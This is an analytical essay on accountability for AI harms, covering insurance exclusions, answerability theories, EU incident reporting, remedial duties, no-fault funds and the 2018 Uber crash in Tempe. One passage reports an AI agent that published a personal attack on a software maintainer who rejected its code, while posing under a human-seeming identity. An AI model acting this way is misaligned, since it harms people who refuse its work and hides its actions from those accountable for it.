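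Insurers have reason to be cautious. Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could let through thousands of faulty products before anyone noticed. The insurer would face thousands of identical claims at once and has little past data for setting a price. The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

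In July 2026, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms for excluding AI from coverage didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Some British insurers have instead started to cover AI explicitly (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

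An insurance exclusion doesn't cancel a company's duty to pay its victims. A large robot company would pay them out of its own funds. A small one might go bankrupt, and the injured pedestrian would then go unpaid despite having a valid claim.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies also use contracts to pass AI losses to one another. JPMorgan Chase's *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), a letter to the bank's suppliers, requires them to ensure their systems comply with the relevant AI laws, because the bank relies on that compliance to meet its own obligations. Such a letter puts a supplier on notice, but to recover its losses the bank would normally also need an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it.

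The bank has tried to limit its losses from customers' AI systems too. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not let just any outside AI agent into customers' accounts (Faridi, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, 2026). Customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The customer may be the cheapest cost avoider, since keeping a password private costs nothing, but only if the bank's warning is clear. The EU's new product liability directive would not help a customer who lost money this way, because it covers injuries and damage but not purely financial losses.

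A clause between the robot company and its suppliers can't reduce a pedestrian's claim, because she didn't sign it. The clause only settles who reimburses the company afterwards, and a supplier that promises to do so can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* advises builders to check whether their contracts assume insurance cover that an AI exclusion may have removed.

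## Answerability as a duty to explain

If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, she may receive $40,000 in compensation without ever finding out why the robot hit her. Even if the money settles her legal claim, the company can still be answerable to her, because it owes her an explanation and a justification of its conduct.

Justifying a decision takes more than listing the causes of an incident. A technician can tell the pedestrian that ice covered the robot's sensor, but only the people who ran the service can say why they thought it acceptable to send robots out in freezing weather. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener contrasts someone who gives this kind of answer with an eyewitness, who only reports what happened.

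### Answering for one's own judgments

Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that people are answerable for whatever reflects their evaluative judgments, which are their conscious or unconscious views about what counts as a good reason for what. It makes sense to ask a man to justify a lie, but not his height. Smith thinks that emotions, many unintentional omissions and even what people notice usually reflect such judgments, so people are answerable for more than their deliberate acts. The engineer who never considered the age of hospitals' scanners may be answerable for that if the reason was that she thought poorer hospitals hardly mattered.

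Smith was replying to the philosopher David Shoemaker, who separates answerability from accountability, by which he means openness to sanctions such as an angry rebuke. In one of his examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she would like something else. She is disappointed and stops hoping. In another, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that George is answerable for both in the same way, and that the affairs are simply much worse. She concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

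Smith's reply is convincing in George's case because he made a choice in both stories. But her account helps little when a harm reflects nobody's judgment, as seems true of many AI incidents.

### Answering to someone

In *Answering for Crime*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes answering for an act from being liable for it. On his account, answering comes first, and a good answer can prevent liability. If prosecutors prove that a woman broke a man's arm, she has to answer for it, but the court acquits her if she shows that she was defending herself. Duff also stresses that people answer to someone in particular. A hospital owes the patient an account of a missed tumour, but it doesn't owe one to every curious stranger.

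Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes what answerability requires in public institutions. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not enough, because it doesn't give any particular forum the chance to question the actor.

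Different forums ask different questions and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. After a missed tumour, the radiologist could have to answer to a medical board, the hospital to an inspector and the software company to a court.

Bovens includes consequences because without them an actor can say as much or as little as it likes. Besides fines, consequences can include a minister having to resign or an official having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" more narrowly, for the explanation that comes before any debate or consequences. The narrower use is better suited to AI incidents, where people may need an explanation of a harm that deserves no penalty. But refusing to explain must still have some consequence. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline's silence about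 its fares against it.

### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He used the case to illustrate "agent-regret", the special sorrow of having been the one who did it. Kiener uses the same case to argue that people can be answerable for harms that are not their fault. On his view, a person is answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict answerability, borrowing "strict" from law, as Duff did before him.

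His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people fail to do what they have reason to do, the reason doesn't disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing.
2. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. He took every reasonable precaution, but his precautions failed to achieve their aim.
3. So he ought to do the next best thing. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would show disrespect to the child and the family.
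4. Answering to the parents is a central part of the next best thing. He should acknowledge his part, explain how he was driving and assure them that he took other people's safety seriously.
5. So he is answerable to them, although he did nothing wrong.

Kiener takes his opening premise from John Gardner. If a father can't take his children to the beach today as he should, he ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener adds that the parents are entitled to hear from the driver even if they already know he was careful, though the driver's answer can be short. Kiener offers the argument as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

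Kiener's argument is weakest where it applies Gardner's principle to a driver who took every precaution. Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to satisfy, and this driver seems to have satisfied his duty completely. Kiener relies on the difference between what the precautions were meant to achieve and what happened. It would be simpler to say that the driver also had a reason not to kill the child and, through no fault of his own, failed to satisfy it.

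One might also doubt that callousness shows a duty to answer. A passenger in the lorry who shrugged at the death would be callous too, but the parents couldn't demand that the passenger justify how the lorry was driven. The passenger's case supports Kiener's two conditions, because the passenger neither caused the death nor had a duty to watch the road.

Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds for driving differently in future, so the death doesn't reflect his judgment. If answering for the death means justifying it, Shoemaker is right. But the parents can sensibly ask how fast the driver was going and whether he had slept, and those choices do reflect his judgment. They also need to ask before they can know that he was careful. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) responds to the related objection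 that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms.

Strict answerability is much less demanding than strict liability. A robot company that took careful precautions must still pay under strict liability, but strict answerability may require only that it explain those precautions, which are a good answer.

### When forty people should explain

Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids off the road. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. The duty to explain doesn't shrink when more people have it. A programmer whose faulty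 backup system never switched on is not answerable for the crash, because the backup played no part in it.

Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He admits that this is a problem, because nobody can question all of them and questioning only a few seems arbitrary. He suggests that people who contributed more have a stronger duty to explain and might have to do so first.

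Institutions have had to solve this problem already. Bovens describes four approaches:

- The organisation answers as a single body.
- The person at the top answers to outsiders, then questions the staff.
- Any member answers for the whole organisation.
- Each person answers for his or her own part, as doctors do before a disciplinary tribunal.

Making any one member of a group answer for everything the group did is unfair to people with narrow roles, such as a statistician who only processed the data. For most AI incidents, it seems best for the company that ran the system to get explanations from its staff and suppliers and then answer to the victim or their family, who then don't have to question each engineer themselves. If someone may deserve blame, a forum will need to hear from that person individually.

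Being picked first is also less unfair when it means having to explain rather than being punished. Explaining in public can still be a heavy burden. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose career collapsed partly because of the publicity of having to account for herself.

Kiener had earlier proposed that people could make themselves answerable by declaring it, as they take on duties by promising. Only someone involved in building or using the system could do this, since a stranger claiming responsibility for a crash might insult the victims. He rejects a stronger proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, who would let a military commander accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. He argues that volunteering can't make a faultless commander deserve blame, and that she deserves it anyway if she is at fault.

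Because nobody may volunteer to answer for accidents, Kiener would allow employers to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. A city might license a robot company only if a named director agrees to answer for accidents, though this would be of little use if the director had no access to the test results. In Kiener's later work, such a declaration gives other people permission to turn first to the person who made it, which removes the unfairness of singling someone out. The declaration therefore no longer has to create a duty where none existed. Kiener (2025) develops both ideas in a book.

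### Opaque models and cautious lawyers

Kiener argues that answering for a harm doesn't require a sophisticated account of how it came about. Even if no one can explain why a neural network mistook a wheelchair for a shopping trolley, the company can still say what it tested, what it knew about wheelchairs, why it thought the system was safe enough and what it has changed since. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering as giving reasons that at least purport to justify an action or attitude. A company can give such reasons for using a model without understanding the model's internal workings.

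This reply only partly works. A company that can't explain its system owes people an explanation of why it used such a system on them. That explanation is easy to give for film recommendations and much harder to give for parole decisions. Some people also have a right to reasons for the particular decision, as refused borrowers do in the United States.

A bigger obstacle is that lawyers often advise clients to say nothing, because an explanation can become evidence in court. An engineer who faces prosecution may have a legal right to stay silent. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and a court can order them to disclose documents, but usually only if someone sues. Some legislatures have tried to make it safer to speak. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. This gives much less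 protection to a company that says it skipped the fog test, which is what the family most needs to know, than to one that only says it is sorry.

A company can also give an incomplete answer, as the robotaxi operator Cruise did to regulators after a 2023 crash. A duty to explain therefore needs penalties for silence and deception, even when no one deserves a penalty for the original harm.

### Claims that accountability can be impossible

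Two works from 2026 argue that some arrangements of people and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use Bovens's definition to look for situations in which no one can fill the actor's role. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they drew up 20 conditions that hinder accountability, such as long supply chains, untraceable errors and managers who are formally responsible but have no authority. They turned each condition into a question and tried the list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

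An OpenClaw agent offered code to the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

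The total of 17 conditions is less striking than it looks, because three of them would count against any current AI system: it is not a legal person, is not a natural person and can't understand or learn from consequences. The agent also had an operator, who was hard to find but could have answered for it. Requiring operators to register their agents might have solved much of the problem. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues accept that new rules could remove most of the conditions. When they call accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", they mean while the arrangement stays the same. The only part that no reform could change is that AI systems themselves can't bear accountability, and few people propose that they should.

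Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem. They treat responsibility for an outcome as something to divide among individual people and machines, subject to four requirements:

- Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one share must be bigger than some minimum.
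- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI systems influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor's corrections change the software's next recommendation. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a system's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. They argue that the loop has some outcomes that no participant can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

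For a loop of three participants, the autonomy threshold is about 0.67. An invented trading system has an autonomy of 0.70, so each participant can have a share of at most 0.30. Their shares total at most 0.90, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility belonging to no one. An invented hospital system, at 0.175, is far below the threshold. Systems without such loops are never affected.

The result depends on three further assumptions. Each AI system's behaviour must mix a policy that follows human wishes with an autonomous one. Participants must have some foresight of an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it. The influences around the loop must settle into a stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which tested whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real companies.

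The requirement about foresight is the hardest to accept. If a drunk driver had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone that night and did, the requirement would limit his share of the responsibility to a thousandth. Usually no one would be responsible for the other 99.9%, even though no AI was involved. Proportional liability is different because it uses the probability, judged after the harm, that each company caused it.

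The proof also seems to have a gap. It moves from the premise that participants' information tells them little about an outcome to the conclusion that they must give it a low probability. But a self-driving car company can be almost certain that its cars will kill someone, even if it knows nothing about which trips will go wrong.

Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out answerability. Carol and Dan can each owe a full explanation of the same crash, so their duties are not shares of a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, which is how courts already treat companies.

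### Investigating without blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates plane crashes and some other transport accidents, is the usual model for explaining an accident without assigning blame. Its investigators work out the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. The agency can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or enforce its recommendations. The manufacturer and the airline usually take part because they know the equipment, but they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

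American law keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use its investigators' factual findings. This gives companies less reason to dispute the conclusions line by line. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to make their own case.

One drawback of the separation is that the manufacturer takes part in the inquiry, despite having an interest in what it finds, while the victims' families do not. The Board also barely counts as a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can't impose consequences for the accident itself. Its reports are valuable mainly because investigators have access to the evidence and don't work for the companies involved.

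Accident investigations begin only after an accident, so learning about near misses often depends on the people involved reporting themselves. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Safety specialists call the wider approach "just culture". Under the EU's aviation reporting rules, this means not punishing staff for decisions that match their training and experience, but still punishing gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts. A common test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised, is whether a similarly qualified person would probably have done the same thing in the same situation.

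At an AI company, a tester who reports that she misread a result would not be punished, but a manager who deleted her report could be. The difficulty is deciding who should judge which mistakes are forgivable. If the manager who deleted the report does, testers will soon stop reporting their mistakes.

### Serious-incident reports in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act takes a more compulsory approach. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

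- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the causes. This restriction is especially important for software because a well-meant update could destroy the evidence.

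These deadlines have little practical use yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of new general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

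Article 73 meets Bovens's conditions better than an NTSB inquiry does, because the authority can question the provider and order it to correct the system. Those powers also give providers more reason to fear being frank. The article has no equivalent of the American rule that keeps the Board's conclusions out of court, so a provider's lawyers will probably read every report before it is sent. The provider owes its explanation to the authority, and Article 73 gives an injured person no right to see the report or question the provider about it.

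## Remedial responsibility as a duty to repair

An authority that receives an incident report can order a company to correct its system, but someone also has to help the people the system has already hurt. Suppose a hospital buys a triage model, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Rosa arrives with nausea and back pain, and the model ranks her low. She waits five hours before a doctor discovers that she is having a heart attack, and the delay permanently weakens her heart. Nobody deserves blame, because the vendor tested the model properly, the hospital checked it on its own patients, and it makes fewer mistakes than the nurses did without it.

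Rosa still needs treatment, and money to replace the wages she can no longer earn. Someone should correct her medical record, which describes the visit as low-urgency, because the model will use it the next time she comes in. Someone should also look for other patients with her symptoms whom the model ranked low, and then retrain or withdraw the model. Rosa may also want an apology.

Remedial responsibility is the duty of particular people or organisations, more than everyone else, to put a bad situation right. The political philosopher David Miller developed the idea to work out which countries should help people in poverty or danger abroad. He begins with a person whom it would be wrong to leave without help, then looks for someone to provide it, whereas a court deciding on liability begins with a defendant and asks whether any rule makes that defendant pay. If no rule does, the case ends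 and the loss stays with the person who suffered it.

The duty to repair can also outlast liability. A company has met its liability once it has paid, but a shopkeeper whose bank account was wrongly frozen by a fraud detector mainly needs the account back.

### Six links to the person in need

Under Miller's "connection theory", the duty falls on whoever has the right kind of link to the person in need. Miller wrote about nations, but Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* argues that churches and possibly professions can have such duties too. Hospitals and software companies seem at least as suitable to bear them, since they make decisions and have the means to carry them out.

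| Link | What it means | Who has it in Rosa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame for the harm | Nobody, though the vendor would if it had hidden bad test results |
| Outcome responsibility | Having made the decisions that led to the harm, with or without fault | The hospital, which relied on the model, and the vendor, which designed it |
| Causation | Having contributed to the harm in any way | The hospital, the vendor, and an ambulance crew whose arrival pushed Rosa down the list |
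| Benefit | Having gained from what caused the harm | The vendor, the hospital, and the patients who were seen sooner |
| Capacity | Being able to provide the remedy | The hospital for treatment and records, the vendor for the model, and either for money |
| Community | Sharing a tie such as family or nationality | Her family and her fellow citizens, through the public health service |

Someone can cause damage without being outcome responsible for it. A nurse who faints and knocks over a computer causes the damage, but it does not result from anything she decided to do. The hospital decided to let software rank its patients, so it is outcome responsible for Rosa's delay in a way that the ambulance crew is not.

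The table also suggests dividing the work. The hospital should treat Rosa, correct her record and search for other patients, while the vendor should retrain the model. If the hospital and the vendor both went bankrupt, the public health service would still have to treat her, because community and capacity would be the only links left.

### How to weigh the links

The links don't show who should replace Rosa's wages. The hospital chose to use the model, but the vendor may be richer and may have gained more from it. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Miller accepts that "there is no algorithm" for such disputes and says people must rely on their intuitions about how much each link matters. That is little help when the hospital and the vendor each have intuitions that favour their own financial interests.

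Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, finds an important flaw in Miller's procedure and proposes a two-tier version. For AI incidents, it would help to separate who must act first from who bears the final cost. Capacity should usually settle who acts first, so the hospital should treat Rosa today, without waiting to agree with the vendor on their shares of the bill. Outcome responsibility and benefit should count for more when the two later argue about those shares.

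When several parties could help, there is a real danger that each will wait for the others. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, compares countries that could stop a massacre with passers-by who see a man collapse in the street. Studies have found that the more people are present, the less likely it is that anyone will help. Each person takes the others' inaction as a sign that the problem isn't serious, or that doing nothing is normal, and no one in particular will be responsible if the man dies. For much the same reasons, a hospital and a vendor could each leave it to the other to warn patients.

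Miller describes two ways to decide who should act. Someone with authority, such as a police officer, can assign tasks, or a shared norm can pick out who should go first. The norms available to countries often conflict, because the nearest country may not be the one with the best-equipped army or the closest historical ties. A hospital and its vendor are better placed because they can agree in their contract, before the sale, who will contact patients, who will correct records and how soon.

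Miller also limits the duty to what a helper can do without an unreasonable burden. This sometimes leaves a "protection gap", where a victim is justified in demanding help but everyone able to give it is justified in refusing. Two volunteers who wrote a free triage program for village clinics could fairly refuse to pay for the lifelong care of a patient harmed by it, but they could hardly refuse to fix the program.

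### Moral entanglement

At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. Goetze (2022) uses this example in *Mind the Gap* to explain "moral entanglement", a connection that makes it unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins.

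Goetze thinks developers are entangled with their systems because, even when a model learns from data, they choose the data, decide what the training should reward and judge when the model is ready. Developers should therefore take on some of the duties a blameworthy person would have, such as apologising, offering compensation, explaining what happened and changing the system. Goetze adds that they can take some credit when their systems do good.

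This fits how many conscientious engineers would feel about Rosa. But Goetze makes the strength of the duty depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity, so a programmer who cares only about her salary would owe Rosa less than a colleague who loves the work. Indifference shouldn't reduce a person's duty, so it seems better to base the duty on how much each person shaped the system and can still change it. Most individual programmers also can't afford to compensate anyone and can't withdraw a product, so their employer has to do much of what Goetze asks of them.

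### Young's shared responsibility

Repairing the harm to one patient may leave its cause in place. Suppose the model ranks people from poor districts too low because it learned from years of records in which those patients received less care. Rosa's hospital can correct her record, and its vendor can adjust the model, but other vendors will keep training models on the same kind of records.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about injustices that many people produce together while mostly following accepted rules. In her best-known example, a single mother faces homelessness because she can't find an affordable flat within reach of her job, although the people she deals with treat her decently. Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a duty to work with others to change it. She wrote, "Political responsibility seeks less to reckon debts than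 to bring about results" (quoted in Erck, *Taking responsibility responsibly*).

Erck asks what such a duty requires of individuals. Young answered that people should consider how much power they have over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong their interest is in changing it, and what they can achieve together. By those criteria, large hospital groups and vendors would bear more responsibility than a nurse who types in symptoms. But the inaction Miller describes is more likely when thousands of people share a duty that has no deadline. Young's account is therefore more useful for planning long-term reform than for deciding what to do about Rosa's next appointment.

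### Six conditions for filling a gap

Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, says that a person or organisation "fills" a responsibility gap by doing some of what a fully responsible party would have had to do. He thinks this is appropriate only under six conditions:

1. The harm, or the threat of it, is more than trivial.
2. The gap was unavoidable, or there were good reasons to let it arise.
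3. Someone is able to do something about the harm.
4. Doing so would serve one of the purposes of holding people responsible, such as compensation or an apology.
5. There is a particular person or organisation that others can fairly ask to do it.
6. There is no other acceptable way to achieve the same good.

The condition about trivial harm excludes a film-rental program that occasionally overcharges someone by up to a dollar, because arranging the refunds would cost more than the refunds are worth. (A million overcharged customers would be another matter.)

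The most important condition for AI is fairness to whoever fills the gap. Da Silva imagines several teams who each build part of a diagnostic tool. Its licence requires them to name one person who will be responsible for the tool's errors. A lottery decides which team must supply the name, and that team chooses its least popular member, who had done little but assist the others. Victims would have someone to pursue, but he would be a scapegoat. Da Silva also thinks it unjust to make one of the main programmers bear all the costs of a tool that benefits thousands of people.

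The second condition is less useful after an incident. Da Silva recognises this, pointing out that a gap that should never have arisen is in one sense unavoidable afterwards. Rosa needs the same help whether or not the hospital was wise to buy the model.

The hospital seems to meet the first five conditions. Whether it meets the sixth depends on the part of the remedy. The hospital need not replace Rosa's wages if a public fund will do so, but no fund can correct her record on the hospital's behalf.

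### What follows reported incidents

After AI incidents, companies often make statements but much less often pay money. In *What Comes After Harm*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public database that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. They found 671 in which someone had done more than make a statement. From a random sample of 200 of these, they identified ten kinds of response, which they grouped under four goals.

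GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then searched the summaries and linked articles for each kind of response. On a test sample of 200 incidents, its labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time on whether a response had occurred and 79% of the time on who had responded.

| Goal | Responses that count towards it | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public protest, and statements by those who caused the harm | 54% |
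| Attribution | Investigations and lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Penalties and compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesigns, recalls, withdrawals, and new laws or policies | 28% |

The categories somewhat overstate how well the companies responded. A denial counts as acknowledgement, as when Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. Remedy includes fines, which usually go to the government. Xiao and colleagues found compensation for the people harmed in only 65 incidents, or 6%. AI companies issued statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. The payments ranged from €3,800, which a Milan court ordered Google to pay a businessman over its autocomplete suggestions, to $10.5 million for people affected by inaccurate background checks.

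These figures don't show how many victims go without a remedy, because newspapers rarely learn of confidential settlements or unannounced software fixes and prefer to cover dramatic cases. Some incidents also call for something other than payment. When users complained that a "hot" filter in the photo app FaceApp reinforced racist standards of beauty, the obvious remedy was to withdraw the filter, and the company did.

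The figure for compensation is also less certain than GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy suggests. It was wrong about compensation in 4 of 20 test cases. Because real cases are rare, a false-alarm rate of just 3% would account for about 30 of the 65 cases it identified, though it may also have missed others. The study is good evidence of what companies do in public but weaker evidence of what victims eventually receive.

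### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays injured people without determining who was to blame. Da Silva suggests trying such schemes before asking any one person to fill a gap, because they spread the cost among the many people who benefit. Adams similarly holds that people often ought to recognise that responsibility for the outcomes of reasonable risks is widely shared.

Suppose hospitals use triage models for 2 million emergency visits a year, and the models' mistakes seriously injure 40 of those patients, who lose $150,000 each on average. A fund that covered these losses would need $6 million a year, or $3 a visit, plus the cost of running it. Injured patients would not have to prove that anyone was careless to be compensated.

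New Zealand has run a much broader scheme since 1974. It covers nearly all kinds of accidental injury, generally replaces 80% of lost earnings, and in return bars most lawsuits for compensation. It also covers injuries from medical treatment, including a failure to treat someone in time, but excludes injuries that result solely from a decision about how to allocate resources or mainly from the patient's existing illness. Rosa wouldn't have to prove fault, but she would have to show that the delay left her heart more damaged than it would have been with prompt treatment. The hospital might also argue that the model was simply allocating its few doctors.

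Congress created the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries in 1986, and a tax on vaccines pays for the awards. The programme makes causation easier to prove by using an official table that lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. The table is possible because doctors know of a limited number of reactions to each vaccine. Nobody could write a similar table for AI in general, but one might be feasible for triage models, with entries such as a heart attack in a patient whom the model had ranked low.

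If every hospital pays $3 a visit into a compensation fund, careless hospitals pay no more than careful ones, so the fund should charge more to hospitals with worse records, as insurers do. Funds also do little beyond paying compensation. New Zealand has a separate commissioner to investigate patients' complaints, and a country with an AI fund would need someone to get records corrected and faulty models withdrawn. The New Zealand scheme would not help a wrongly rejected borrower, because it covers personal injury and not the loss of a loan.

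### Whether the richest party always pays

If the ability to help creates a duty, victims might pursue whoever has the most money. Athol Williams makes a related criticism in *Ranking Agents of Justice*. He says that researchers studying when companies should remedy injustice typically use capacity alone to decide who should act, which he considers too simple.

Miller's theory avoids this because capacity is only one of six links. A wealthy bank across the street from the hospital could easily pay Rosa's wages, but it didn't choose the model or gain from it. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that it may be better for someone who wrongfully causes harm, even blamelessly, to bear the cost than for victims or uninvolved people to do so. "Even blameless wrongdoers are not like bystanders," it says. The hospital didn't act wrongly, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, but the hospital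 is much less like a bystander than the bank is.

Wealth will matter more if the vendor can't pay, which gives companies a reason to make themselves unable to pay. A rich software group could sell its triage model through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Benefit is a useful link to the duty to repair here, because the parent company that collects the profits has gained from the model wherever the group keeps its money.

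### Whether repair lets wrongdoers off

Brooks raises a more serious objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*. Under Miller's theory, a country that is to blame for suffering elsewhere might not be the one that has to relieve it. Similarly, if the vendor had hidden bad test results, the hospital might have to treat and pay Rosa while the vendor kept its fee.

The hospital can help Rosa first and then recover the cost from the vendor. It would be unfair if the hospital couldn't recover it. Treating her doesn't make the vendor's managers any less blameworthy or stop a prosecutor from charging them. Repair is more dangerous when a wrongdoer offers it in exchange for silence. If the vendor paid Rosa generously on condition that she told nobody about the fault, she would be better off, but other patients with back pain would still be at risk, so settlements shouldn't be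 able to hide a continuing danger.

Companies may also put off repairs because they fear that fixing a system will be taken as an admission of fault. Under the rules of American federal courts, if the vendor retrains its model after Rosa's injury, her lawyers generally can't use the change to prove that the old version was defective or that the vendor was negligent. They can still use evidence of what the vendor did before the fix, such as old test results.

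## Crashes of automated vehicles

Self-driving cars record their detections and actions many times a second, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash in more detail than other AI incidents. The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, 49, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

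The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened |
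|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her about 350 feet ahead. Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | It predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It made the same two predictions in turn |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her |
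| 1.2 | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path. The software held back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

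Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous. But the car didn't alert Vasquez when the delay began, and it travelled about 60 feet before the delay ended. By then the car couldn't avoid the crash within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

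Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well the braking would have worked. After the crash, Uber's engineers solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

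Until autumn 2017, Uber also had two people in each test car, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The NTSB cited extensive research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, especially when failures are rare.

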